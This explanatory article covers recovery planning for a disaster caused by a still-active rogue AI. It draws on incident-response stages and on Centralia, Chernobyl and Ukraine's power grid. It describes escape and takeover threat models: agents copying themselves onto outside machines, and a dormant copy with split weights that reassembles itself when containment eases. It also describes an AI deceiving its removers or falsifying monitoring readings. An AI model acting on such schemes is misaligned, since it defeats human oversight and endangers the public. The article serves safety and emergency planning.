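# Recovery from a disaster caused by a misaligned AI that is still active

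## What does it mean for the AI behind a disaster to be still active?

Recovery from a disaster caused by a still-active AI concerns what people can restore, and in what order, while the AI system that did the damage still exists and could do more. The subject involves both AI safety and emergency planning. Recovery plans usually assume that the cause has ended or will fade, as a flood or an earthquake does. But an AI system is software, and if it is on enough machines, it can keep running after people decide to switch it off.

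No disaster of this kind has happened. Most of the work directly about it appeared in 2025 and 2026 and draws heavily on fields with more experience, above all computer security.

### Weights, running copies and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes on a very large collection of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. Copying the finished weights costs far less, because they are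 only data.

A model's weights are inactive until a person or program loads them onto suitable hardware and supplies an input, from which the model produces an output. Engineers call this inference. Each loaded instance of the model is a running copy, and one set of weights can support thousands of copies at once. Stopping one copy does not affect the others or the stored weights. "Switching off the AI" is therefore ambiguous, because a company can stop every copy it knows about and still leave behind weights from which a new copy can start.

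An AI agent is a model with extra software that lets it plan, use tools and act with little or no human oversight. It can create files, operate websites or hand parts of a job to other agents. An agent with the right passwords can also change things on other people's machines, so the danger goes beyond bad advice from a chatbot.

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intended. One ordinary cause is that developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more correct than before. Another cause is that the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when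 they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same kind of error might do harm in a system that manages accounts or machinery.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Misalignment is the cause researchers discuss most, but a person could also design or instruct a system to escape control.

### Loss of control

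Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI system running beyond the control of any person or organisation, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the best-known chatbots and coding agents, can do many kinds of task.

Their glossary has a looser wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and the difference matters for recovery. Whether a clear path exists depends partly on what people know at the time, whereas the cost of regaining control is a fact about the situation that they may discover only months later. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a still broader definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that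 stopped responding to its operator's commands would meet that definition, even if no disaster had occurred. The strict definition suits this subject best. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts it for a similar reason, to keep attention on catastrophes, and makes "extremely costly" and "impossible" the top level of a classification.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control in this sense requires three things. The AI needs abilities that could defeat human control, such as evading monitoring or copying itself to new hardware. It also needs a propensity to use them that way. Finally, people have to deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing can obtain new machines, while a customer service chatbot normally can't.

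Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think even human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That judgement deserves less weight now, because it predates the incidents of the following summer, in which AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, points to evidence that current systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Even so, a review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios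 and treats this as grounds for continued monitoring. Some planning also seems reasonable, given how bad the outcome could be and how long the preparations would take.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company runs AI agents that maintain software for its customers, including banks and electricity firms. The agents begin copying themselves to machines the company does not own, in several countries. Card payments fail in one region, then in others, and parts of the power supply go down. The company shuts off its own servers, but nobody knows how many copies remain on other machines or where they are.

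Whether this counts as loss of control depends on what the investigators find. If they can list every affected machine within a week and wipe them all, the episode is a serious cyber incident with a clear way to end it. If copies are on home computers in countries that are not cooperating, the episode probably meets the strict definition of loss of control.

### Containment, eradication, recovery

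The usual plan for such an event comes from the handling of computer break-ins. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which an organisation prepares, detects and analyses an incident, works through containment, eradication and recovery, and then reviews what it has learned. Containment means measures such as shutting down a system, disconnecting it from the network or disabling some of its functions. These limit the damage and give the response team time to work out a remedy for the particular intrusion. Some are meant to be brief, such as the guide's examples of an emergency workaround that the team will remove after four hours and a temporary one that will last two weeks.

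NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that when the old cycle was current, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two. Now, they write, recovery often takes weeks or months, and another incident is certain to follow at some point. They still speak of containing, eradicating and recovering, but they no longer treat the response as a separate episode with its own team and a clear end. So the idea that recovery begins once the trouble is over had weakened in ordinary computer security before anyone applied it to a rogue AI.

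Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, carries the three stages over to AI:

- Containment stops the AI from acting or spreading freely. He directs it at the things an AI system needs in order to operate on a large scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The AI may survive this stage.
- Eradication removes every copy that could resume the harmful activity. Gruetzemacher's own term is "threat neutralization".
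- Recovery restores the functions and institutions that a society needs, to a level that it can sustain.

In his scheme, detection and verification come before all of these, but he doesn't address them, which is a large omission when nobody can count the copies.

The order of the first two stages matters because containment acts mainly on the AI's surroundings. Suppose, in the hypothetical case, that governments cut network links and close several data centres. The remaining copies can no longer reach each other or the payment systems, and the disruption stops. But the weights are still on the machines where the agents put them, any passwords they collected still work, and the software flaws that let them in are still unpatched. After ten days, shops are running short of food because supply chains depend on the same networks, so the governments reconnect them. The agents then regain nearly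 everything they had on the first day. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment too soon "resets the clock".

The second round might even begin from a worse position than the first. Reserves of food, fuel and public patience would be lower, and Gruetzemacher points out that a restarted AI could have learned from its failed attempt. But people would have learned too, and the value of containment depends a good deal on how they use it. If they spent the ten days closing the flaws and replacing the passwords, the agents would return to less favourable conditions.

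The problem is hard because containment does damage of its own, which grows every day. Officials would face strong pressure to lift containment before they could show that eradication was complete. Gruetzemacher writes at one point that people must remove the AI's capacity to operate freely before recovery, but later that containment alone is enough for recovery to begin, though recovery will be easier and less painful if eradication succeeds. The second position looks more realistic, because people who have lost electricity and payments will start rebuilding as soon as they can, even if the search for copies is unfinished.

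### Four conditions that "still active" can cover

In the simplest case, copies of the AI are still running on machines that responders have not found or cannot reach. The copies are continuing whatever caused the harm, or doing something else. This is dangerous, but it leaves traces, because running copies use computing power and usually have to communicate to do damage.

A dormant copy leaves far fewer traces than a running one. Its weights are stored somewhere but not loaded, and nothing happens until some event starts it. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might arrange this in advance by splitting its weights into pieces and storing them across many consumer devices, together with a small program that has the credentials to reach them. The program monitors the news. When reports indicate that governments are relaxing containment, it reassembles the model over the network and gives it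 a prompt that the AI wrote before its defeat. He concedes that such a distributed copy might run with very long delays, and that gathering the credentials would take long planning and considerable skill in hacking or persuasion. The scheme is speculative, and nobody has shown a system carrying it out. If it worked, a quiet network after a successful containment would look the same whether the last copy was gone or dormant. The first sign that a copy had survived would be a relapse, the return of the harmful activity after it seemed to have stopped.

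Other copies may be confined to known places where they can do little, perhaps because people lack the means to remove them or want to study them. Security teams sometimes study human intruders this way, steering them into a sealed-off environment to gather evidence. A confined AI may still be running, in which case its confinement depends on the people who maintain it. Gruetzemacher notes that such an AI could try to persuade or deceive the people working to remove it.

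In the last condition, everyone knows where the AI is running, and it keeps running because people need it. Entrenchment is the degree to which an AI is built into systems that people depend on, so that removing it causes harm. Suppose that one electricity firm in the hypothetical case has let the company's agents balance supply and demand for years, and no longer employs anyone who can do the job. Shutting the agents off could itself cause a blackout. The AI is then still active because the firm, in effect, keeps deciding to leave it on.

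All four conditions could easily hold at once in the case above, and each calls for different work. Running copies have to be found and stopped, and a search for dormant ones may have no obvious end. Confinement needs guards for as long as it lasts. The electricity firm's first task is to train people.

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

Gruetzemacher also divides loss of control by its origin. In the adversarial type, an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. In the accidental type, humans lose control because of how people and systems interact. His examples are a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it or cannot agree to switch it off, AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene, and AI systems whose behaviour becomes coordinated in ways that none of their makers planned, such as a runaway competition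 for energy.

This resembles the distinction Bengio and colleagues draw between active loss of control, where AI systems undermine control measures, and passive loss of control, where people come to rely too heavily on AI. The two distinctions don't quite match, because Gruetzemacher would call a sudden cascade among trading programs accidental, but it has little to do with gradual over-reliance.

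He separates the two types because he thinks they need opposite treatment. For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They work if the trouble comes from things moving too fast or being too tightly connected, since breaking the connection ends it. Because an adversary adapts to what the responders do, he recommends countering one with increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

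The argument is convincing for fast cascades and for outright hostility. It is less convincing for dependence, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental. Cutting off the electricity firm's agents and then resetting them would leave the firm as dependent as before. He does accept, though, that some accidental cases will be hard to neutralise and that the types can overlap. He also describes deeply embedded systems whose combined behaviour resembles an attack although no system is pursuing one.

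In the hypothetical case, nobody would know the type on the first day. Agents that spread because of a badly written instruction to keep a service available could look much like agents that spread to escape shutdown. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important and that his framework does not yet explain how. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they reset quickly and let the agents back into their networks. If they make the opposite mistake, they may keep payments and power down for weeks while they look for an opponent that does not exist.

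## How do communities recover when the hazard does not end?

Researchers have studied several places where people had to rebuild while the hazard that harmed them continued. Two of the best known are Centralia, a Pennsylvania town above a burning coal mine, and the land around the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Both are imperfect guides to a misaligned AI, which, unlike a fire or radiation, could deliberately obstruct rebuilding. But they show how a hazard with no clear end affects the people who live with it, which the usual model of disasters explains poorly.

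### The disaster cycle

Emergency planners commonly divide their work into four phases. Mitigation reduces the harm from a future event, for example by keeping houses off a flood plain. Preparedness covers plans, training and supplies. Response means saving lives and limiting damage during the event and just after it, and recovery is the longer work of repair. Planners usually draw the phases as a circle, because a community that has recovered starts preparing for the next event. Coetzee and van Niekerk (2012), in *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle*, write that officials and scholars had used the model for 30 years with little agreement about its origin.

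The circular model of disaster phases suits a river that floods every few decades. It rests on the assumption that everyone can see when rescue is over and repair can begin, as they can when floodwater goes down. *Local administration and risk management* links the model to disasters that recur periodically and points to another assumption, that some "empowered and capable agent" can carry out all the phases in order. Both assumptions would be doubtful if copies of an AI were still running in several countries, some of which would not cooperate.

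The current definition of recovery from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is more flexible than the circle. UNDRR's *Recovery* (2017) describes restoring or improving the livelihoods, health, assets, systems and activities of a community affected by a disaster, so as "to avoid or reduce future disaster risk". Strictly, this does not require the hazard to be over, but the surrounding language implies that it is. The only risk mentioned is a future one, and the definition refers to the principle of building back better, which UNDRR's *Build back better* (2017) places in the phases "after a disaster". An older UN definition, which the European project ASSET reproduces, explicitly limits recovery to decisions and actions "taken after a disaster". A planner could stretch the 2017 wording to cover a town above a burning mine, but it would not help her decide when to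 start rebuilding or how much money to hold back for the fire.

Disaster researchers have criticised the cycle for years. In *From rigidity traps towards reparative disaster governance and management*, Eriksen, Kirschner and colleagues (2025) argue that it still shapes standard policy and locks people into rigid rounds of decisions. In *Stop going around in circles*, Bosher, Chmutina and van Niekerk (2021) propose replacing the circle with a helix, which leaves more room for time and for the root causes that make some people more vulnerable than others. These critics would make the sequence less rigid, but they focus mostly on vulnerability that persists from one disaster to the next. Older work by sociologists is more useful when the hazard itself persists.

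### Stuck in the warning stage

In *The Real Disaster Is Above Ground*, the sociologists Kroll-Smith and Couch (1990) studied Centralia, a Pennsylvania town of about a thousand people with a fire in the coal mines beneath it. They surveyed the town's adults in 1982, and 368 (57 per cent) responded. The next year Kroll-Smith lived for eight months in a rented house in the danger area. They call this a chronic technological disaster, a long-lasting disaster that people caused and that only technology could ease or end.

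Their theory starts from the stages of a natural disaster. A community goes through warning, threat and impact, then takes stock and rescues survivors, and finally moves on to remedy and recovery. The dangerous part can be very short. There were several weeks of warning before Mount St Helens, a volcano in Washington State, erupted in 1980, but less than an hour passed between the threat stage and the start of rescue. After the impact, survivors can see what has happened and what needs doing, and they tend to help each other, forming what researchers call a therapeutic community.

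In a chronic disaster, people get stuck in the stages of warning and threat. Nobody in Centralia could point to a moment when the worst had passed. Carbon monoxide from the mine fire has no colour or smell, and a child's cough might come from the gas or from an ordinary cold. Exposure also varied from street to street, so the harm looked like a private problem for particular families. Official assessments contradicted each other. According to Kroll-Smith and Couch, people in this position form groups with others who read the signs as they do, and each group then interprets new evidence to fit what its members already believe.

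The groups in Centralia formed out of fear, before there was much visible damage to repair, and they disagreed about what the danger was. Some wanted the government to move everyone out, while others thought relocation would destroy the town more surely than the fire. The town eventually had at least seven citizens' groups, and the conflict included threatening phone calls, slashed tyres and a firebombing.

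Couch found in *Environmental contamination, community transformation, and the Centralia mine fire* that a dramatic event usually makes such a dispute worse. One side takes a cluster of cancer cases as confirmation of its fears, while the other attributes it to coincidence or poor statistics. He also argues that because a contamination disaster has no obvious peak, the community has to handle the emergency and the recovery at the same time. People then argue about who gets money for rebuilding while they are still arguing about whether anyone is safe.

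Blame is another source of division. Freudenburg (1997), in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, contrasts the therapeutic community with the "corrosive communities" that tend to follow technological disasters. Unlike a hurricane, a chemical spill can leave a company facing lawsuits, and its lawyers try to limit what it must pay. Freudenburg argues that their work often ends up blaming the victims, dividing the community and delaying the start of recovery. Their work can also make people doubt the institutions they depend on, which makes official reassurance less useful when people need it most.

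Centralia's residents had no company to blame for the fire, so they blamed the government and each other. Couch thinks the authorities were partly responsible for this. They treated the fire as an engineering problem and gave little attention to keeping the town united, so whenever a project failed, people asked whose fault it was.

This theory relies heavily on Centralia, though Kroll-Smith and Couch also draw on other cases, especially Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near a chemical dump. Centralia may have been unusually fragile. Kroll-Smith and Couch call the town loosely organised, and Couch describes how a coal company had made most of the important decisions there for decades, which left it with weak institutions. Perhaps the town would have split under any serious strain.

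A later comparison weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. *A tale of two mine fires* (Mercuri, Couch and Drazenovich, 2021) looks at Tresckow, another working-class coal town of about 1,000 people, 25 miles away. A mine fire began there in 2012 and caused similar concern at first, but it was put out and the town avoided Centralia's conflict. Mercuri (2023) attributes the difference to the physical character of the fires, the governments' responses and the involvement of a company at Tresckow. Because all of these differed at once, we can't tell from the comparison how much each mattered. It does suggest that a declining coal town can get through a mine fire without severe internal conflict if the fire ends.

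### Centralia

The Centralia fire was first reported on 27 May 1962, in a surface mine pit at the edge of town where people dumped rubbish. The most widely accepted explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *The Centralia Mine Fire*, is that borough workers burned the rubbish to tidy the area before a public holiday. The fire spread to the coal and then to the old tunnels. Crews tried dousing it with water, covering it with clay, digging trenches, and filling the mine with sand and ash. By 1978 the state and federal governments had spent $3.3 million with limited results, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's official chronology, *Borough of Centralia, Columbia County*.

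For most of that time the fire did little visible damage. Gas drove three families out in 1969. In February 1981 the ground opened under a twelve-year-old boy, who saved himself by holding on to a tree root. In 1983 a federal study estimated that extinguishing the fire would cost $663 million. Congress instead provided $42 million to move people, and between 1985 and 1991 the government bought 545 homes and businesses. In 1992 the state began compulsory purchase of the remaining 53 properties, and some owners fought it in court for about twenty years. Five owners remained in 2013.

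The fire is still burning. Dan (2026), in *Orașul-fantomă care arde de peste 50 de ani*, a Romanian news article, reports that the state's August 2025 inventory listed it as a confirmed active fire and that the 2020 census found five residents in the town. By 2012 the fire had affected about 400 acres, and the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection estimated that it could burn for more than a century. It sometimes advances rapidly, then does not move for months. Places that have burned out and cooled can flare up again when the ground collapses and exposes fresh coal. The department's answer to whether people could return and rebuild once the fire cools is "Probably not".

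This possibility of relapse affects how Pennsylvania classifies its mine fires. *PA Underground Coal Mine Fires* (2025) classifies a fire as "dormant" rather than "out" if inspectors have seen no heat, smoke, steam or dying vegetation for more than five years. A fire counts as "out" only if workers have excavated and extinguished it, filled the hole and restored the surface.

The people of Centralia recovered better than the town, which has almost disappeared. Most of those who left told Kroll-Smith and Couch that moving had been good for them, and many got bigger houses. Couch doubts that "recovery" is the right word for such cases, because a contaminated community seldom regains what it had, and he prefers "transformation".

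### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The next day the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people where most of the plant's workers lived. Over the following weeks they evacuated the area within about 30 kilometres of the plant. Around 115,000 people had to leave in 1986, and roughly 220,000 more moved in later years from contaminated areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

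Emergency workers enclosed the ruined reactor at Chernobyl in concrete and steel within seven months. The other three reactors went back into service, largely because Ukraine needed the electricity, and people worked inside the exclusion zone to run them until the last one closed in December 2000, fourteen years after the accident. More than a thousand people, most of them elderly, also moved back to their villages in the zone without permission, and a small number still live there.

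The hazard at Chernobyl is much weaker than it was, because radioactive substances decay at known rates. Caesium-137, which accounts for much of the remaining contamination, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so about 40 per cent of the original amount was left in 2026. Some of the plutonium will last for tens of thousands of years. In 2016 engineers moved a steel arch over the old enclosure. They designed it to last a century and to let crews dismantle the wreckage inside. A drone made a hole in the arch in February 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found later that year that the arch could no longer confine radioactive material as intended. Even a hazard that weakens predictably can need decades of maintenance, and the people responsible may have to do that work during a war.

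### Removing the hazard, living beside it, or leaving

Removing the hazard is the best outcome if people can afford it, and with mine fires in Pennsylvania they often can. In an older survey of the state's hard-coal fields, Philbin counted at least 50 mine fires since 1945, of which 33 had been controlled or abated and 17 were still burning. The 33 include three fires considered dormant only because nobody could see any sign of them at the surface, so the true number may be slightly lower.

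The cost of fighting a fire depends heavily on how far it has spread and how easily crews can reach it. In 2025 Pennsylvania spent about $1.3 million and four months on a burning heap of coal waste (Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection, *Duncott North Refuse Bank Fire Extinguishment*). A $17.5 million effort in November 2026 targeted a larger fire of the same kind at Locust Gap (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *A mountain of coal waste is burning*, 2026). Neither site had the tunnels that made the Centralia fire so difficult to fight. The cost at Centralia grew as the fire moved from a rubbish pit into the mine, so early action is probably very valuable against a rogue AI too.

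Living beside the hazard is cheaper at first, but the spending never ends. State and federal agencies have drilled more than 2,000 boreholes around Centralia to find, monitor and control the fire. As of 2012, officials inspected the surface every month and measured underground temperatures every year. Some people live beside a hazard because they have no choice. In India's Jharia coalfield, the first fires started in 1916, and 65 were burning in 2007. Many residents are too poor to leave, according to the Prindle Institute, and they stay to mine coal illegally. They depend for their living on the coalfield that endangers them. This is a form of the entrenchment described earlier, in which an electricity firm cannot do without the agents that threaten it.

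Leaving protects people reliably but gives up the place. It worked fairly well in Centralia because the residents had somewhere to go. Some moved to a new development a few miles away, and most stayed near friends and relatives. The response at Love Canal combined approaches. The residents left first, engineers then dealt with the waste, and officials eventually declared most of the area safe. New people moved in, but when Couch was writing, others still disputed that it was safe.

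### How far the analogy goes

The analogy is weakest when it comes to leaving. Families who left Centralia moved to places with working banks, shops and courts, and the government was able to pay for their houses. If a rogue AI had spread across the world's computer networks, there might be nowhere like that to go. A hospital could partly escape by disconnecting its machines, but it would still need drugs from suppliers who had not disconnected theirs. For most people, the situation would be closer to Jharia's than to Centralia's.

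These hazards also have no aims. Officials can say that the Centralia fire is unlikely to threaten another town because flooded tunnels and bands of rock block its path, and the fire will not look for a way around them. It also can't tamper with the thermometers, so a cold borehole is trustworthy evidence, though incomplete. An AI working against the people rebuilding could look for ways around barriers and falsify the readings used to track it, so it needs separate treatment. Even an AI with no hostile purpose would lack the natural limits of a fire or radiation. Coal runs out and caesium decays, but a stored copy of a model's weights is just as capable after thirty years if the storage survives.

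In some respects the AI case could be easier. A deleted copy leaves no poison in the soil, so nobody would have to abandon a region for a century. The harm would be of a kind that Kroll-Smith and Couch describe using two terms from the anthropologist Anthony Wallace. The "maze" is the familiar people and objects around us, and the "way" is the shared understanding of how to get through it. An earthquake destroys some of both, but a chronic disaster can leave the maze intact and ruin the way. After a rogue AI disaster, people might see the same cash machines and phones as before but not know which of them to trust.

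## What changes when the cause works against the rebuilding?

A mine fire can ruin a newly repaired street only if the street lies in its path, whereas an opponent can wait until the repair is finished and then attack the street because it was repaired. War is the best available guide to rebuilding against a hostile AI, because people have long experience of rebuilding against such opponents in wartime. It is an imperfect guide, since a rogue AI would also have something in common with a pandemic.

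### Earthquakes, pandemics, wars and rogue AI

Hazards differ in how long they persist, whether they adapt to what people do, and whether anyone chooses their targets.

| Hazard | Persistence | Adaptation | Deliberate choice of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Minutes, then aftershocks that become rarer | None | None |
| Pandemic | Years, sometimes indefinitely | Mutation and selection, without foresight | None |
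| War | Until one side gives up or both agree to stop | Planning and experience | Yes |
| Rogue AI | As long as the weights and hardware to run them survive | Possibly planning, with copies sharing what they learn | Yes, if it is adversarial |

The virus behind Covid-19 shows that a hazard can adapt without intelligence. As more people became immune to the early strains, variants that could evade some of that immunity spread more easily and became common, so health planners had to expect their vaccines to become less effective. Unlike a virus, an army might well attack electricians in order to delay repairs to the power grid.

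An accidental loss of control could look like a pandemic, with copies of the AI spreading wherever conditions allow and causing damage without a plan, while an adversarial AI would be more like an army. Each property in the table already has a precedent, so any argument that AI is a new kind of hazard has to depend on how it combines them.

The strongest part of that case is that an AI can copy itself. A country that loses its best engineers needs years to train others, whereas a new copy of an AI has all the skill of the old one as soon as it starts. Viruses copy themselves too, but they can't plan. An AI could also probe thousands of networks in the time a repair crew takes to drive to one substation. And it might run on the equipment that people are trying to restore, so reconnecting a data centre might give it more computing power. Ukrainian crews who repair power stations don't face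 this problem, because their work doesn't supply Russia with missiles.

Defenders can copy software too, and can put a clean version on many machines at once. An AI without robots or human helpers would also struggle to destroy heavy equipment that it could not reach through a control system. On balance, each property of a rogue AI seems to have appeared in earlier hazards, but no past hazard has combined skilled planning with the ability to copy itself easily. Lessons from war should therefore apply best where they concern an opponent's choices, and less well where they depend on how slowly armies replace their losses.

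### Chance and strategy

An opponent's choices change where defenders should spend their money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) distinguish probabilistic risk, which comes from chance, as with a flood, from strategic risk, which comes from an adversary with an interest in the outcome. They find that a defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on priority sites when the risk is probabilistic, and spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites when the risk is strategic. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

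Suppose a town has $8 million to protect three sites from a disaster. Without protection, the power station would suffer $10 million in damage, the water plant $8 million and the telephone exchange $5 million. Each dollar spent on a site prevents a dollar of damage there.

If the threat is a flood, the town needs to know how likely each site is to flood. Say the yearly chance is 10 per cent at the power station, 30 per cent at the water plant and 20 per cent at the exchange. A dollar spent at the water plant then prevents 30 cents of expected damage, more than at either other site, so the whole budget should go there. The expected loss at the other two sites is $2 million a year.

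Now suppose an attacker can hit any one site. It would ignore the water plant and attack the power station, costing the town $10 million. The town would do better to spend $5 million on the power station and $3 million on the water plant. An attack on any of the three sites would then cost $5 million, so the attacker would gain nothing by choosing one over another. Dividing the budget in proportion to the possible damage at each site would leave about $6.5 million at risk at the power station.

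*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives the general rule, which follows the same logic. Here, b is the damage at an unprotected site and a is the damage that each unit of spending prevents. Against an attacker, the defender picks a common level of damage, θ, and spends (b − θ)/a on every site where b is above θ and nothing on the rest. The budget determines θ, and a larger budget allows a lower θ.

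The model also implies that rebuilding in stages can require taking protection away from a site as the budget grows. This can happen only when the defender has several kinds of resource, rather than a single kind such as money. In one example, a defender with one unit of a resource should put it all on the first of two sites. When two units of a different resource arrive, the best plan moves the original unit to the second site, which limits the worst possible loss to 0.4, compared with 0.68 if it stays. So it would be wise to make early defences movable where possible, for example by using mobile equipment.

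*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who chooses both where to attack and how much effort to make. Better defences may discourage the attacker or provoke a greater effort to make up for the lower chance of success. As the number of possible targets grows, protecting them one by one becomes less cost-effective, because the attacker can move to something less defended. This makes "all-hazards" measures, which help whatever the cause of the disaster, more attractive.

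That does not contradict the advice to spread resources, because the two models are built for different questions. Golany and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed budget among sites, while Zhuang and Bier also ask whether protecting sites is the best use of the money. Zhuang and Bier do not object to broad measures such as intelligence and border security. They present their results as qualitative because the numbers their model needs are hard to estimate in practice.

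In the same model, a defender who acts first can sometimes deter an attack completely. This probably applies less to a rogue AI. Deterrence works if the attacker would lose more than it gains by attacking, and an AI with plenty of stolen computing power might lose almost nothing by trying again.

Past frequencies are also a poor guide to an adversary because an adversary can adapt to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that terrorists can research different ways to attack before choosing one. A defence based on estimated attack probabilities may therefore change those probabilities. A rogue AI that could read the defenders' plans would make this problem worse.

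In the early days, people may not know whether the AI is adversarial. The example suggests preparing for an attacker when in doubt. Using the spread-out plan when the threat is only a flood raises the expected loss from $2 million to $3 million, while using the flood plan against an attacker raises it from $5 million to $10 million. These figures are specific to the example, but the spread-out plan limits the damage from any single event, whatever the cause. All-hazards measures such as spare parts, offline records and staff who can run equipment by hand also avoid the need to guess.

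### Ukraine's power system

Ukraine's power system is the best current example of rebuilding against an opponent. Russia has attacked it throughout the full-scale invasion that began in 2022, and Ukrainian crews have kept repairing it. Before 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that operators could turn up or down as needed. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1 GW. By mid-January 2026, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, the system could provide only about 11 GW while demand reached 18 GW. Some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day.

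Crews repaired a lot after the winter. In June, Ukraine's deputy energy minister, Artem Nekrasov, said they were working on 4 GW of capacity and planned to restore 6.2 GW before the next winter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine needs 6.2 GW of power restored before winter* (2026). That would be about two-thirds of the 9 GW that Russia had damaged since the start of the previous heating season.

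Some of the repairs did not last until winter. In October, Vitalii Zaichenko, head of the state grid operator Ukrenergo, said that strikes had hit thermal plants that were due to be ready for the cold, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Recent Russian strikes darken Ukraine's winter energy outlook* (2026).

Kyiv's three combined heat and power plants have a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. In October, Olena Pavlenko, head of the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, presumed that most of them had been completely destroyed again, despite repairs since the previous winter, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii* (2026). She could not be certain because the authorities do not publish the extent of the damage.

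Russia has also changed its targets. Green Deal Ukraina, a research project, finds that the attacks focused on high-voltage substations in the winter of 2022–23 and on thermal and hydroelectric plants in the next two winters. Before the winter of 2025–26, they shifted towards gas production, heat and power plants, and local substations. Zaichenko told reporters that by October 2026 Russia was attacking the high-voltage lines. This is roughly what the strategic models predict of an attacker who looks for weak points, though changes in Russia's supply of weapons might explain some of it.

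Because the attacker chooses its targets, total generating capacity can be a misleading measure of recovery. On 7 November President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, yet Kyiv and other regions had serious shortages because strikes had damaged the substations and lines that deliver it (Outlook India, *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*).

Repair crews still achieve a lot. The energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in November 2026, its highest monthly figure of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those were in the Odesa region, which has fewer than 2.5 million people, so the total must count many homes more than once. The record therefore reflects the number of new outages as well as the crews' skill. DTEK says it has repaired some facilities dozens of times.

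Ukraine's methods fall roughly into protection, spare parts and dispersal. Workers have surrounded equipment with sandbags, anti-drone nets and reinforced concrete. The IEA says these barriers, along with air defence, have repelled some attacks. Standard parts and stockpiles speed up repairs, but stocks run out. Fakty's *РФ повредила 8,5 ГВт генерации* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said equipment reserves were almost exhausted and protecting the system would have cost much less than constantly restoring it. Skilled people are scarce too. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* summarises a Green Deal Ukraina study that puts the staff shortage at critical facilities at 25 to 30 per cent.

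Dispersal means replacing a few large plants with many small generators, some of which can supply a local area even when it is cut off from the main grid. They are harder to target and easier to restore, but Pavlenko doubts that they can meet Kyiv's needs. They could also make the grid more vulnerable to a rogue AI. The IEA warns that a dispersed system has thousands of possible entry points for a cyberattack. If a thousand generators use the same control software, one flaw might let an attacker disable them all. Standard parts raise a similar problem, so defenders against an AI would want some variety in their software, even though variety slows repairs.

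The cost of Ukraine's recovery has kept growing while repairs go on. The latest joint assessment by its government, the World Bank, the European Union and the United Nations estimates direct damage across all sectors at $195.1 billion by the end of 2025, 10.8 per cent more than the previous assessment. It puts recovery needs at $587.7 billion over ten years (United Nations in Ukraine, *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage*). The number of damaged or destroyed energy facilities rose by 21 per cent (Euromaidan Press, *World Bank maps Ukraine's deepest scars*, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) puts the cost of rebuilding and modernising the energy sector at $90.6 billion, up 34 per cent.

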